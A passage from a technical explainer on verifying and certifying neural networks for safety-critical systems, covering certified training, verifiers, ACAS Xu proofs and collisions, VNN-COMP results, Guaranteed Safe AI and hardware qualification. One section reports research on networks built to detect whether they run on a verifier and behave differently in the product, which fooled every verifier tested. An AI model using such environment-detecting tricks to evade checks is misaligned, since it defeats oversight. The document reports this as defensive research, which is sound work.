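If the loss includes a penalty for a low provable minimum, the training algorithm reduces w. When w is 0.5, engineers can prove that y stays above 0.65. But if the correct answer at the point in the last column is 0.8, the network is wrong by 0.1. When w is 0, the bound is exact, but the network no longer responds to h₁. Certified training makes this trade-off across millions of weights, so the resulting networks are easier to verify but less accurate.

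*Learning Better Certified Models from Empirically-Robust Teachers* (De Palma, 2026) describes how researchers reduce the loss of accuracy. In adversarial training, an algorithm searches for small changes to each training image that cause mistakes, and the network learns from the changed images. The search may miss the worst change, so its estimate is too optimistic, whereas the estimate from intervals is too pessimistic. Recent methods mix the two. In the small network with w = 1, a search might find a minimum of 0.8 while the intervals give 0.6, and an equal mixture would train on 0.7.

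Surprisingly, training with tighter bounds tends to produce worse networks. De Palma attributes this to loose bounds responding more smoothly and continuously to changes in the weights. Engineers therefore often train with loose interval bounds, then use a more precise solver to prove the finished network's properties.

### The accuracy cost of a guarantee

Most researchers measure the loss of accuracy on CIFAR-10, a collection of 32-by-32-pixel photographs in ten categories. Ordinary accuracy is the share of unchanged test images that the network classifies correctly. Certified accuracy is the share that it classifies correctly with a proof that no change to the image up to a stated size would alter the answer.

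There are two common ways to measure the size of a change. De Palma allows each colour value to change by up to a set number of brightness steps out of 255. *LipNeXt* (Hu, Hu and Fredrikson, 2026) limits the total distance, as in the Lipschitz formula. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 values, so a total distance of 36/255 allows one value to change by 36 steps, or all of them by about 0.65 of a step. The two measures do not convert directly into each other.

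| Network | Permitted change | Ordinary accuracy | Certified accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| De Palma | 2/255 per value | 81.6% | 64.4% |
| De Palma | 8/255 per value | 55.2% | 35.1% |
| Hu and colleagues | 36/255 in total | 85.0% | 73.2% |
| Hu and colleagues | 108/255 in total | 85.0% | 43.3% |
| Hu and colleagues, with generated images | 36/255 in total | 92.7% | 81.7% |
| Hu and colleagues, with generated images | 108/255 in total | 92.7% | 55.8% |

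De Palma's certified networks learn partly from a "teacher", a network of the same design given only adversarial training. The certified networks were less accurate than their teachers on unchanged images. For changes of 2/255, the teacher classified 88.2 per cent of these images correctly and the certified network 81.6 per cent. For 8/255, the figures were 78.2 and 55.1 per cent. The teachers also resisted more attacks, but a solver could certify the 2/255 teacher on only 1.2 per cent of the 500 images tested, and the 8/255 teacher on none.

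Better proofs would recover only part of the lost accuracy, because most of it is lost during training. At 2/255, the certified network withstood a standard set of attacks on 70.6 per cent of images, so even a perfect solver could raise the certified figure by at most about 6 points. At 8/255, the possible gain is just over 1 point.

Hu and colleagues built Lipschitz-bounded networks with up to 2 billion parameters and found that accuracy kept rising with size. On ImageNet, their largest network reached 57.0 per cent ordinary accuracy and 41.2 per cent certified accuracy at a total distance of 36/255. At a distance of 1, it reached 41.0 per cent ordinary accuracy and 22.4 per cent certified accuracy, up from 14.2 per cent certified for an earlier network.

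More data helps too, but with diminishing returns. Brau and colleagues cite a finding that doubling the training set added about 5 per cent to certified accuracy on CIFAR-10. They also cite a projection that even uncertified robustness would level off at about 90 per cent, which would take around 10³⁰ arithmetic operations to reach. The current record-holding network, at 74 per cent, took more than 10²¹.

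For image recognition, a team gives up much accuracy and still has no guarantee for a large share of images. An uncertified image may not cause an accident, and results from a ten-category benchmark may not carry over to a pedestrian detector. But the safety argument must still cover the uncertified images, and a team that adds a monitor to do so is back on the adaptation route. These figures do not apply to a network with four inputs, such as the motor controller, where a small certified model may lose very little accuracy.

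### True guarantees that do not make a system safe

No crew could use a braking-distance network that answers "10,000 metres" to every input, even though it would have several desirable properties. It never under-estimates, it is monotone because its answer never falls when the speed rises, and its Lipschitz constant is 0.

Image certificates have the same problem. Brau and colleagues stress that a certificate shows that an answer is stable, not that it is correct. Certified accuracy includes correctness only because researchers know the right labels for their test images. A car on the road has no such labels, so a certificate calculated there covers only stability.

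The permitted changes are also small compared with what happens outdoors. If dusk halves the brightness of a scene, a pixel value of 200 falls by 100 steps, compared with the 2 steps allowed in De Palma's milder setting and the 8 in the stricter one. Rain, a turned head or a different coat may change an image even more. A certificate at either size helps against sensor noise and some deliberate attacks, but it doesn't show that the model will work at dusk.

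A property can also be too weak because of what it compares the network with. The braking-distance guarantee compares the network's output with the reference. If the reference assumes a dry runway and the runway is icy, the output can exceed the reference on every landing and the aircraft can still run off the end.

A reviewer can look for a weak property by trying to describe a useless or dangerous model that has it. For the braking distance, the constant answer of 10,000 metres shows that the requirement needs an upper limit as well:

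f(x) ≤ N(x) ≤ f(x) + m

where m is the largest excess that crews can tolerate.

Monotonicity is a weak property by itself, but it makes this stronger one much easier to prove. Suppose the reference gives 600 metres at 60 metres per second and 620 at 61, and the network gives 625 and 645. Because both increase with speed, the network's answer stays between 625 and 645 for all speeds in this range, and the reference's stays between 600 and 620. Checking the two endpoints therefore proves that the network over-estimates by at least 5 metres (625 − 620) and at most 45 (645 − 600) at every speed in between.

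With four inputs and 100 steps for each, this takes 100 million comparisons, as many as the exhaustive test of a four-input function described earlier. Unlike that test, it also covers the values between the steps, because of monotonicity. The method doesn't work for an input if the braking distance rises with it over part of its range and falls over the rest. Engineers then have to use a solver to prove the limits for the trained network.

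## Proving that a trained network meets its specification

A verifier is a solver that proves properties of a trained network. Engineers give it the network, a set of inputs and a property the outputs must satisfy, such as limits on the braking distance. The verifier searches the set for an input that breaks the property. If it finds one, the engineers have a counterexample they can run and study. If it establishes that none exists, it has proven the property for every input in the set. If it runs out of time, it has neither proven nor disproven the property.

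### Splitting the problem into cases

The small network used above to explain certified training also shows how a verifier improves on interval arithmetic. Its output is y = h₂ − h₁, where h₁ = max(0, x₁ − x₂) and h₂ = max(0, x₁ + x₂ − 1), and both inputs lie between 0.9 and 1.1. Suppose y must stay above 0.7. Interval arithmetic gives a lower bound of only 0.6, so it cannot prove that y meets this requirement.

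A tighter method keeps track of how each quantity depends on the inputs. The difference x₁ − x₂ lies between −0.2 and 0.2, and over that range h₁ never rises above a straight line drawn between its end points:

h₁ ≤ 0.5 × (x₁ − x₂) + 0.1

The sum x₁ + x₂ − 1 is never negative for these inputs, so h₂ is equal to it. Subtracting the limit for h₁ gives

y ≥ 0.5x₁ + 1.5x₂ − 1.1

The right-hand side has a minimum of 0.7, when both inputs are 0.9. This raises the provable minimum from 0.6 to 0.7, which is still not quite enough to prove that y is above 0.7.

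To finish the proof, the verifier splits the problem. The function in h₁ either passes its input on or returns zero, depending on whether x₁ exceeds x₂. Within each case, the whole network is a simple linear formula:

| Case | h₁ | y | Range of y |
|---|---|---|---|
| x₁ is at most x₂ | 0 | x₁ + x₂ − 1 | 0.8 to 1.2 |
| x₁ exceeds x₂ | x₁ − x₂ | 2x₂ − 1 | 0.8 to 1.2 |

In the second row x₁ cancels out, which interval arithmetic could not use. In both cases y stays above 0.7, and together they cover every input, so the proof is complete. If the requirement had been 0.85, the verifier would have returned a counterexample, such as both inputs at 0.9, where y is 0.8.

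This network needed one split because only one of its two neurons could be in either state. Each additional neuron of that kind can double the number of cases, so ten can produce 1,024 cases and 300 can produce about 2 × 10⁹⁰. *Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017) showed that verifying even simple properties of such networks is NP-complete, so no known method stays fast in the worst case.

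Verifiers are useful because most problems are easier than the worst case. Each split narrows the ranges of later neurons, which leaves many of them with only one possible state. A good verifier therefore calculates bounds first, splits only where they are too loose, and recalculates them after every split.

### The ACAS Xu collision avoidance networks

The best-known networks in this field come from an early prototype of ACAS Xu, a system that tells an unmanned aircraft how to turn to avoid another aircraft, called the intruder. Its designers calculated the best advice for many situations in advance and stored it in a lookup table. The table needed more than 2 gigabytes of memory, which was a concern on certified aircraft computers.

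Researchers therefore trained 45 neural networks to reproduce the table, one for each combination of five previous advisories and nine values of the time until the two aircraft reach the same altitude. Each network has five inputs: the distance to the intruder, two angles and the speeds of both aircraft. It scores five possible advisories: "clear of conflict", which means no turn is needed, and a weak or strong turn to the left or right. The system chooses the advisory with the lowest score. Together, the networks take up less than 3 megabytes.

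Compressing the table into neural networks made its advice harder to check. Engineers can check a table entry by entry, but a network also gives an answer for every point between the entries. Developers had tested the system in 1.5 million simulated encounters, but Katz and colleagues considered this insufficient to rule out faulty behaviour in the networks.

The verifier Reluplex extends the simplex method, a standard algorithm for solving systems of linear equations and inequalities. It treats the input and output of each neuron as separate variables and lets their values be temporarily inconsistent while it searches for a counterexample. It then repairs the inconsistencies one by one, splitting a neuron into two cases only after repairing it five times. Each ACAS Xu network has 300 neurons in its hidden layers, and splitting about 10 per cent of them often settled the states of the rest.

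Katz and colleagues checked ten properties, some on a single network and others on most of the 45. The table shows seven of them.

| Property | Held | Failed | Undecided |
|---|---|---|---|
| If the intruder is distant and much slower, the score for "clear of conflict" stays below a limit | 41 | 0 | 4 |
| In similar conditions, "clear of conflict" is never the worst option | 1 | 35 | 0 |
| If the intruder is directly ahead, the advice is never "clear of conflict" (two properties) | 42 each | 0 | 0 |
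| If the intruder is near and approaching from the left, the advice is "strong right" | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| If the vertical separation is large, the advice is never a strong turn | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| If the vertical separation is large and the last advice was "weak left", the advice is "weak left" or "clear of conflict" | 0 | 1 | 0 |

The remaining three properties each concerned a single network, and all three held. Proving the first property for 41 networks took about four and a half days of computing time.

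In the last row, Reluplex disproved the property by finding an input for which the network disagreed with the lookup table. Simulations had already suggested such a discrepancy. The developers planned to retrain the network, so they would have to repeat any proofs for it.

The second property failed on 35 of 36 networks. The networks are strongly biased towards repeating their previous advice, so they may keep advising a turn after the intruder is far away. That may well be harmless, but the property was supposed to describe correct behaviour, and the researchers decided that violating it was acceptable after they had seen the result. An assessor should ask for a reason to accept the behaviour that does not depend on the network having failed.

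Katz and colleagues also tested how far they could disturb an input before the advice changed. For one input, a disturbance of 0.05 in the network's scaled inputs could change the advice, but a disturbance of 0.025 could not. They could prove this stability for all inputs only on small networks, because the proof compares two copies of the network, which doubles the number of neurons.

These networks fall between the two routes. Their developers trained ordinary networks to imitate a table and kept them small to save memory, as a team on the adaptation route might. Although they had not designed the networks for proof, a verifier could handle them at that size, which gave engineers the kind of evidence that the native route aims for. The case is encouraging for other functions with few inputs and a precise reference, such as motor control, but it offers little evidence about networks that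 process camera images, because they have no table to imitate.

### Collisions despite the proofs

ACAS Xu is meant to prevent collisions, but none of the ten properties states that it does. Each property concerns a single output from a network, while a collision depends on a long series of outputs, because the system issues new advice every second and each turn an aircraft makes changes the next input. Engineers call properties of a single output open-loop and properties of the whole process closed-loop.

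Bak and Tran (2022) tried to prove the closed-loop property in *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype is Unsafe*. They assumed perfect sensors, immediate and exact turns, and an intruder that flies straight at a constant speed, all of which favour the system. A real system has to cope with much harder conditions, but it should at least be safe under these.

Their method works backwards from a near mid-air collision, which they defined as two aircraft at the same altitude and less than 500 feet (about 150 metres) apart horizontally. They divided all such situations into about 1.27 million groups by position, speed, heading and previous advice. For each group, they calculated where the aircraft must have been one second earlier and ran the networks to check whether they would have given the advice that led there. They repeated this until no earlier situation was possible or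 the aircraft were more than 60,760 feet (18.5 kilometres) apart, where the system is not yet active. In the second case, they had found a path from a safe start to a near mid-air collision.

To make the calculation finite, the researchers rounded the aircraft's positions, speeds and headings to a grid before passing them to the networks. The rounding could have caused a collision found this way, so they replayed each one with the original networks.

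The search usually found real collisions within a minute. In one, the system ordered a turn as soon as the intruder came within range, but its own aircraft was too slow to get out of the way. In another, the aircraft was already moving away from the intruder's path when the system turned it back into that path. In a third, the advice switched from a weak left turn to a strong right turn a few seconds before the collision, just as the intruder passed directly behind the aircraft and the angle to it jumped from −180 to 180 degrees. Bak and Tran suspect that this jump in the input caused the collision.

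Safety could be proved only for a narrower range of conditions. The version with rounded inputs never collides if the aircraft flies at 1,000 to 1,200 feet per second (roughly 1,100 to 1,300 kilometres per hour). The proof took 32 minutes and 3.7 million checks. The system is meant to work from 100 feet per second upwards, so the proof covers less than a fifth of its speed range and excludes any drone slower than an airliner. At 964 feet per second, the original networks again allowed a collision.

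Random testing would have missed many of these cases. Bak and Tran ran 100 batches of 1.5 million simulations under the same favourable assumptions. When both aircraft stayed at the same altitude, the simulations produced an average of about 17 collisions per batch. When one was climbing or descending towards the other's altitude, they produced only about seven collisions in all 150 million runs. The backward search found collisions at more extreme speeds than any of the simulations did.

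The word "unsafe" in the title needs some qualification. The developers judged ACAS Xu by how much it reduces the overall number of near collisions, and a system can greatly reduce that number while causing a few new ones. Some of the failures may also come from the original advice in the table or from the system's limited range, which even a perfect copy of the table would share. But neither explains the case in which the aircraft turned back into the intruder's path, and a regulator would want to know about that case even if the system reduced near collisions overall.

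The proofs from 2017 and the collisions from 2022 do not contradict each other, because they answer different questions:

| Claim | What engineers need to establish it |
|---|---|
| The network never advises "clear of conflict" when an intruder is directly ahead | The network |
| The network gives the same advice as the table | The network and the table |
| An aircraft that follows the advice avoids an intruder flying straight | The network and equations of motion for both aircraft |
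| A real aircraft avoids real intruders | All of these, plus evidence that the equations, sensors and reaction times match reality |

A manufacturer can easily present a proof of the first claim as if it supported the last. An assessor can prevent this by asking which physical quantities appear in the property. If the property doesn't include position, speed or distance over time, the proof concerns only the network.

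Open-loop checks can still find serious faults early. Cofer (2023) reports that Marabou, another verifier, showed that a collision avoidance network did not turn the aircraft away from an incoming intruder at the minimum distance. Closed-loop analysis is unnecessary for a network that fails this way.

### A safety net for the table's advice

In *Towards Certification of a Reduced Footprint ACAS-Xu System* (2021), Damour and colleagues tried to keep the memory savings without losing the safety of the table by combining the networks with a conventional component that contains no machine learning. Pagetti (2023), who worked on the design, describes this component as a safety net, used where the networks do not reproduce the table well.

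Engineers can find where the networks are unreliable by comparing them with the table before the aircraft flies, so this does not have to be detected during the flight, as it would with a monitor that watches for danger.

The size of the safety net depends on how much of the table the networks fail to match. Pagetti gives the table's size as 4 gigabytes and the networks' size as 3 megabytes. Suppose that the networks match 99 per cent of the table, an invented figure, and the safety net stores the original entries for the rest. The safety net then needs 40 megabytes, more than ten times as much as the networks, though the whole system is still about 90 times smaller than the table. If the networks matched only 80 per cent, the safety net would need 800 megabytes.

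The design establishes the second claim in the table above. It can make the compressed system as good as the lookup table, which is a sensible aim for a manufacturer that already has approval for the lookup table. It does not show that the lookup table's advice prevents collisions, so someone has to establish that separately.

### Rounding the inputs instead

Bak and Tran rounded the inputs only for the analysis, but engineers designing a new system could also build the rounding into the product. The network would then receive a finite number of different inputs, and engineers could run it on every one.

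The exhaustive test described earlier misses all values between the steps. If the product itself rounds every measurement to the nearest step, the network never receives those values. The method works for any type and size of network and needs no solver, since engineers only have to run the network. Bak and Tran think it could be attractive for certification.

The rounding usually makes the controller slightly less precise, and the approach fails once there are many inputs. Ten inputs with 100 steps each give 10²⁰ combinations. Engineers can use a coarser grid, but then the controller reacts in larger jumps.

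### Network sizes that verifiers can handle

Since 2020, researchers have compared their verifiers in an annual competition called VNN-COMP. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) reports the latest results. Each question consists of a network, a property and a time limit, and the time limits for one set of questions can total at most six hours. A correct answer adds 10 points to a verifier's score, and an incorrect one subtracts 150.

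Three verifiers answered all 186 questions about the ACAS Xu networks within those limits. In 2017, checking one property took days. The hardware has also changed since then, but computing time is no longer a serious obstacle for networks of this size.

| Networks | Parameters | Inputs | Questions | Best share answered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu | 13,000 | 5 | 186 | 100% |
| Remaining life of aircraft parts | 60,000 to 262,000 | 400 to 800 | 62 | 100% |
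| Two-level lattice networks | 17,000 to 67 million | 2 | 32 | 100% |
| VGGNet-16, photographs | 138 million | about 150,000 | 18 | 100% |
| Tiny ImageNet, photographs | 3.6 million | 9,408 | 200 | 89% |
| CIFAR-100, photographs | 2.5 to 3.8 million | 3,072 | 200 | 80% |
| Road signs, binary networks | 0.9 to 1.7 million | 2,700 to 12,000 | 45 | 80% |
| Vision transformers | 68,000 to 76,000 | 3,072 | 200 | 100%, next best 61.5% |

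The number of parameters is a poor guide to how hard a network is to verify. The largest network in the table, VGGNet-16, had a perfect result, but some of its questions allowed only a single pixel to change. The lattice networks have up to 67 million parameters but only two inputs. The number of neurons that can change state within the set of inputs matters more, and it depends on the size of that set as well as the network's size and structure.

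A property also counts as "answered" when a verifier finds a counterexample to it. For the road signs, the best verifier found counterexamples to 36 of the 45 properties and left nine undecided, and no verifier proved any. That counts as answering 80 per cent of the properties, but for a manufacturer the network would have failed.

The transformers are tiny, with two or three layers, and classify about 60 per cent of ordinary test images correctly. Even so, most verifiers performed poorly on them when the permitted change was only one brightness step out of 255. An engineer who wants to use a large transformer for perception cannot rely on these tools to verify it.

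**Networks trained to be verifiable.** Certified training helps but does not remove the problem. Kaulen trained six image networks with a leading method and gave a verifier up to 1,000 seconds for each of 60,000 questions. The verifier failed to settle 2,994 of them, on which it spent about 35 days of computing time.

Two of these networks, one a wider version of the other, show how this affects a design decision. Both classify CIFAR-10 photographs with permitted changes of 2/255.

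| Network | Ordinary accuracy | Proven robust and correct | Undecided |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 83.5% | 66.0% | 6.6% |
| Wide | 85.4% | 60.3% | 14.3% |

If all the undecided images were robust, the wide network would reach 74.6 per cent and the standard one 72.6 per cent. The wide network may therefore be better, but a safety argument can only count images that have been proven robust, and the wide network has fewer of those.

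Some questions in the competition concern a machine's closed-loop behaviour over its whole future. Engineers can reduce such a question to one about a single step if they find a rule that separates safe states from unsafe ones. They then prove that no state on the safe side is a collision and that no step leads from the safe side to the unsafe side, so a machine that starts on the safe side never collides.

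The warehouse truck's speed limit from the projection layer example is such a rule. The truck is on the safe side as long as v²/2 ≤ d, where v is its speed and d is the free distance ahead. If the controller brakes fully whenever v²/2 reaches d, the truck stays on the safe side until it stops, however long it has been driving.

For more complicated machines, researchers train a second network to provide the rule. One set of questions in VNN-COMP combines this network, the controller and the equations of motion into a single large network, so an ordinary verifier can check them together. The machines have only two to six state variables. Three verifiers answered all 12 questions, and the properties held in six cases and failed in six. A separate competition, which Sasaki and colleagues (2026) describe as complementary to VNN-COMP, covers closed-loop behaviour more generally.

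### Wrong answers from verifiers

A proof is only as reliable as the program that produced it. Eight of the 13 verifiers in the 2026 competition gave at least one answer that the organisers counted as incorrect or that lacked a valid counterexample. Most of these answers came from an early prototype, but the overall winner also gave one.

The competition probably misses some mistakes, because the organisers usually do not know the right answer. If two verifiers disagree, the one reporting that the property fails has to produce a counterexample. A verifier that wrongly reports a proof therefore loses points only if another verifier finds a counterexample.

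The verifier ACT reported a proof for all 200 transformer questions, while the overall winner managed 123. But the designers of this set had removed almost every image for which they could find a counterexample, so a program that answered "proven" every time would also have scored 100 per cent. Ladner and colleagues warn that the set may not reveal faulty verifiers. ACT's proofs may still be correct, but it gave ten incorrect answers on other questions, so its result needs confirmation.

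Manufacturers can protect themselves by running two verifiers that work differently and by including some properties they know to be false. In the long term, the organisers want verifiers to produce a written proof that a separate, simpler program can check. This would greatly improve safety assessment, because engineers would only have to trust the simpler program.

### Rounding errors that invalidate a proof

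Most proofs treat a network as a formula with exact numbers, but computers round. A common format keeps about seven significant digits, and in that format

(16,777,216 + 1) − 16,777,216 = 0

because the computer cannot store 16,777,217 and rounds it down. If it does the subtraction first, the result is 1. The same sum can therefore have two different answers depending on the order of the operations, and a network adds up thousands of products.

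Jia and Rinard (2020), in *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error*, showed that floating-point errors can invalidate real robustness proofs. They took a trained network that a verifier had certified as robust and searched efficiently for inputs that contradicted the certificate, but they first had to alter the original images slightly. *Getting a-Round Guarantees* (2022) reported counterexamples within the certified radius of unaltered test images.

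One remedy is to calculate with intervals that are always rounded outwards, so that they are guaranteed to contain the exact result. Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025) argue in *No Soundness in the Real World* that this is not enough, because the intervals bound the exact output, which the product never calculates. The product's result depends on the precision and order of operations on its own computer, which may even vary from run to run.

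To demonstrate this, Szász and colleagues built networks that detect where they are running. For example, a neuron that calculates the sum above could return 0 on the verifier's computer and 1 in the product, and the rest of the network could behave differently depending on the result. Their networks misled every verifier the researchers tested.

The practical risk depends on who supplied the network and on the margin by which the property holds. These networks were built to deceive, and a manufacturer that trains its own network is unlikely to produce one by accident. The risk is greater for a manufacturer that buys a network from a supplier it does not fully trust. Accidental rounding errors matter mainly when the margin is small. The small network at the start of this section never falls below 0.8, so a proof that it stays above 0.7 has a margin of 0.1, which is far larger than the rounding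 error of a few additions. A proof that it stays above 0.79999999 would be unreliable, because rounding error could exceed the margin.

Even the ACAS Xu proofs are subject to rounding error, because Reluplex rounds as it calculates. Katz and colleagues limited the accumulated error to one millionth but did not claim a guarantee. The VNN-COMP organisers classify a counterexample separately if it breaks the property only within a tolerance of 0.0001, because different software may disagree about it. Engineers should therefore require a margin in every property and state how they chose it.

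### Guaranteed Safe AI

Some researchers want to extend proofs from small controllers to much more general AI. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple et al., 2024) proposes a framework with three parts. A world model describes mathematically how the AI's actions affect its surroundings. A safety specification defines which effects are acceptable. A verifier provides a proof, which others can check, that the AI meets the specification according to the world model.

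Bak and Tran's analysis has the same structure on a small scale. The equations of motion are the world model, the 500-foot distance is the specification, and the backward search is the verifier. The proposal is to apply this structure to systems such as power grids or supply chains, whose models would be far too large for people to write and check by hand.

The UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) backed *Safeguarded AI*, a programme based on similar ideas, with £59 million. The programme originally included work on a language for world models and specifications, on machine learning and on applications. It was also meant to build agreement that powerful AI should operate only behind a "gatekeeper", which allows an action only if there is a proof that it is safe.

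ARIA (2025) has since cancelled the machine learning part of the programme because it expected other developers to produce most of the necessary capabilities soon anyway. Ammann, who directs the programme, also considers international agreement on gatekeepers less likely than before. The current plan, which Ammann set out in *Safeguarded AI* in May 2026, moves the £18 million reserved for machine learning to mathematical tools. These are now meant to let AI agents write models, specifications and proofs in large numbers, while people check the specifications and assumptions. The first applications are in cybersecurity, and ARIA is spending £22 million on eight projects to find out whether AI can help prove the correctness of widely used software and hardware. The programme ends in 2027.

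The most serious objection to the framework is that nobody can model the physical world exactly, so the real system can behave differently from the model that the proof covers. ACAS Xu is about as favourable a case as possible, with two aircraft, simple equations and five possible actions. Even so, Bak and Tran had to leave out sensor errors, delays and intruders that change course. A street is harder to model because it has pedestrians, ice and drivers who ignore red lights.

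Defenders can reply that an inexact model is still useful if it includes everything that may really happen. If an aircraft turns at between 2.5 and 3 degrees per second, the model can allow the whole range, and a proof then holds for the real aircraft whatever its exact turn rate. Ammann wants the programme's models to express this kind of uncertainty as well as probabilities, so that a specification could limit the probability of harm instead of excluding harm altogether. She also proposes monitors that check during operation whether observations still fit the model, and backup controllers for when they do not.

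The reply works for quantities with known limits, such as turn rates and braking forces, but it is weaker for human behaviour. Bak and Tran point out that no system can guarantee safety against an intruder that is faster and manoeuvres with hostile intent. Engineers therefore cannot prove anything useful with a model that allows every possible behaviour, and if they exclude some behaviour, they need evidence that it will not occur. If they use probabilities instead, they have to estimate them from data, and supporting a claim of one failure in 100 million hours again takes hundreds of millions of hours of data. The proof moves the statistical problem from the network to the model of its surroundings. The problem may be easier to solve there, because engineers can use data about braking or wind for many products, and the data remain valid when they retrain the network.

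The framework suits software and computer chips better, because people designed them and precise descriptions of them already exist. Ammann cites an earlier American programme in which verified software components, including the operating system kernel seL4, withstood sustained attacks on a manned helicopter. Such proofs have so far taken an enormous amount of human work, which AI could reduce. Manufacturers of safety-critical products may first benefit from proofs about the conventional software around a network, such as its monitor, rather than about the network itself.

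## Running the model on hardware and software that can be qualified

Engineers usually collect proofs and test results for the network on a workstation. The product runs a different program, on a different chip, and the evidence only counts if that program gives practically the same answers and the chip executes it reliably. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (2026) points out that ISO 26262 requires evidence for individual software components as well as for the process. This includes components that existed before the project and the tools engineers use to build the product. Four requirements matter most for a network:

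| Requirement | Example of a failure on the truck | Usual evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Known worst-case execution time | The depth image arrives after the truck should have braked | Analysis of the program and processor |
| Detection of hardware faults | A flipped memory bit changes a parameter | Duplicate processors, error-correcting memory, self-tests |
| Separation from other software | The route planner overwrites the network's memory or uses up its computing time | Memory protection, reserved time slots |
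| Traceability | The chip executes an operation that nobody designed | Links between each piece of code and the design |

### Worst-case execution time

*Designing Neural Networks for Real-Time Systems* (2020) warns against equating real-time execution with fast execution. If the truck needs a depth image every 100 milliseconds, it can use a network that always takes 90 milliseconds, but not one that averages 20 and occasionally takes 300.

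Execution time varies partly because a processor keeps recently used data in a small, fast memory called a cache. Fetching a number from the cache might take 4 clock cycles, while fetching it from main memory might take 200. To find an upper limit on execution time, an analysis tool examines the compiled program, works out the longest path through it and uses a model of the processor to calculate the most time each step could take. The tool therefore needs the program and a detailed description of the chip.

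Most networks suit this analysis because they do the same multiplications for an empty road as for a crowded one. The software that processes their output is often unsuitable because its workload depends on the scene. Many object detectors produce several overlapping boxes for each object and compare the boxes in pairs to remove duplicates. Ten boxes need 45 comparisons and 1,000 boxes need 499,500, so the software is slowest when the road is most crowded. Engineers can limit the number of boxes, but they then have to show that the limit never makes the detector miss a person.

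Graphics processors (GPUs), which run most large networks, are harder to analyse because manufacturers rarely publish enough about how they schedule work. Engineers instead time many runs and add a margin. If a million runs all finish in time, then by the 3/*p* rule the chance of a late result is below 3 in a million per run. At 10 images a second, that could still mean one late result about every nine hours.

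A simple watchdog timer can stop the truck when no result arrives in time. Late results then cause unnecessary stops instead of collisions, which is acceptable for a truck but not for an aircraft.

### Hardware faults in a network

Chips for safety functions often have two processor cores that run the same instructions in lockstep while a comparator checks that their results agree. The chips' memory stores extra bits used to detect, and often correct, a flipped bit. Under ISO 26262, dangerous single faults that no safety mechanism covers may account for at most 10 per cent of the hardware's failure rate at ASIL B, 3 per cent at ASIL C and 1 per cent at ASIL D.

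The harm from a flipped bit depends on which bit flips and how the number is stored. If a parameter is 0.5 in the common 32-bit floating-point format, flipping its last bit changes it by less than one ten-millionth. Flipping the leading bit of the exponent turns it into about 1.7 × 10³⁸, which can overwhelm every other number in the layer. With 8-bit integers that represent values from −1 to 1, the worst single flip changes a parameter by only 1. Reduced precision therefore limits the damage from a flipped bit, although engineers usually choose it for speed.

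Engineers can also check the arithmetic without doing it all twice. Suppose a layer multiplies the inputs 5 and 6 by these parameters:

| | First input: 5 | Second input: 6 | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| First row | 1 | 2 | 17 |
| Second row | 3 | 4 | 39 |
| Column sums | 4 | 6 | 56 |

The two outputs should add up to the result for the column sums, and they do (17 + 39 = 56). If a fault changes 39 to 55, the outputs add up to 72 and the check fails. For a layer with 128 outputs, the extra row adds less than 1 per cent more multiplications. With floating-point numbers, the check needs a tolerance for rounding, so it misses faults smaller than that tolerance.

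Running the network twice on the same GPU is simpler but doubles the computing time. Comparing the results can reveal a temporary fault, such as one caused by a stray particle, but a permanently damaged circuit may give the same wrong answer both times.

### From a research framework to a vehicle computer

A team adapting existing AI usually trains its detector in a research framework such as PyTorch or Keras, on computers much larger than a vehicle can carry. It exports the trained network to an exchange format, often ONNX (Open Neural Network Exchange). A program called a graph compiler then rearranges the network for the vehicle's chip. It merges neighbouring operations, replaces some with faster equivalents and may reduce the precision of the numbers. Finally, the chip maker's libraries carry out the arithmetic.

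Merging layers, for example, reduces traceability. Suppose one layer calculates 2x + 1 and the next multiplies the result by 3 and adds 4. The compiler can replace both with 6x + 7. This is mathematically equivalent, but neither original layer exists in the product, and the rounding is slightly different. Some compilers also time several routines on the chip and keep the fastest, so two builds of the same network may contain different code.

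Many of the libraries come as compiled files without source code, so a manufacturer cannot review them line by line or measure how much of their code the tests exercise. It can ask the supplier for safety evidence, replace the library, or treat the library's output as untrusted and check it with a monitor.

Valot, Fabre and colleagues (2025), in *Implementation of airborne ML models with semantics preservation*, consider three ways a manufacturer can justify trusting a conversion tool: qualifying the tool, showing that it has enough experience in service, or reviewing the network before and after conversion. Without one of these, it is unclear whether the converted network is still equivalent to the original. Reviewing a conversion is realistic for a network with three layers but very laborious for one with hundreds.

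### The Apollo study

ISO 26262's coding guidelines are meaningless for a network's parameters, but they still apply to the program that loads the parameters, multiplies them and passes on the results. It was unclear whether existing driving software followed these guidelines when Tabani, Kosmidis and colleagues examined Apollo in *Assessing the Adherence of an Industrial Autonomous Driving Framework to ISO 26262* (2019). Apollo is a widely used driving framework from the Chinese company Baidu that runs on a mix of processor types.

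Tabani and colleagues measured Apollo's compliance with many of the standard's recommendations on software design, implementation and testing. They attribute the doubt about compliance to the software's origins. Much of the code in automated driving comes from the mainstream market, and its developers never intended it for cars or any other critical use. Automated driving software is also larger and more complex than the software for a car's other functions.

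GPU programming makes the problem worse because GPU programs routinely pass memory addresses as pointers and reserve memory while running. Both practices make mistakes hard to find, so the guidelines restrict them. A team that follows the guidelines strictly may have to rewrite the code that runs the network, even if it leaves the network's parameters unchanged.

Later work has mostly tried to isolate or replace parts of such software. In *A Multi-Domain Software Architecture for Safe and Secure Autonomous Driving*, Belluardo, Stevanato and colleagues split Apollo between two operating systems on one computer. Linux runs the components that need its many features, a real-time operating system runs the critical ones, and a hypervisor (a program that divides a computer between several operating systems) keeps them apart. In their prototype, they moved Apollo's control component from Linux to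 Erika, a real-time operating system for cars. A Linux crash should no longer stop the controller, but the controller still acts on whatever the perception software outputs.

ROS 2 is an open-source framework that passes messages between a robot's components, and the company Apex.AI had its own version certified for ASIL D. Pangercic (2021), in *How Apex.AI Certified ROS 2 According to ISO 26262 ASIL-D*, told developers of Autoware, another open driving system, that they would need a certified framework before they could sell a fully certified driving stack. Apex.AI sells such a framework, so it has an interest in the argument, but the argument is sound because nobody can rely on a detector if the framework can lose or delay its messages.

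### What a platform certificate covers

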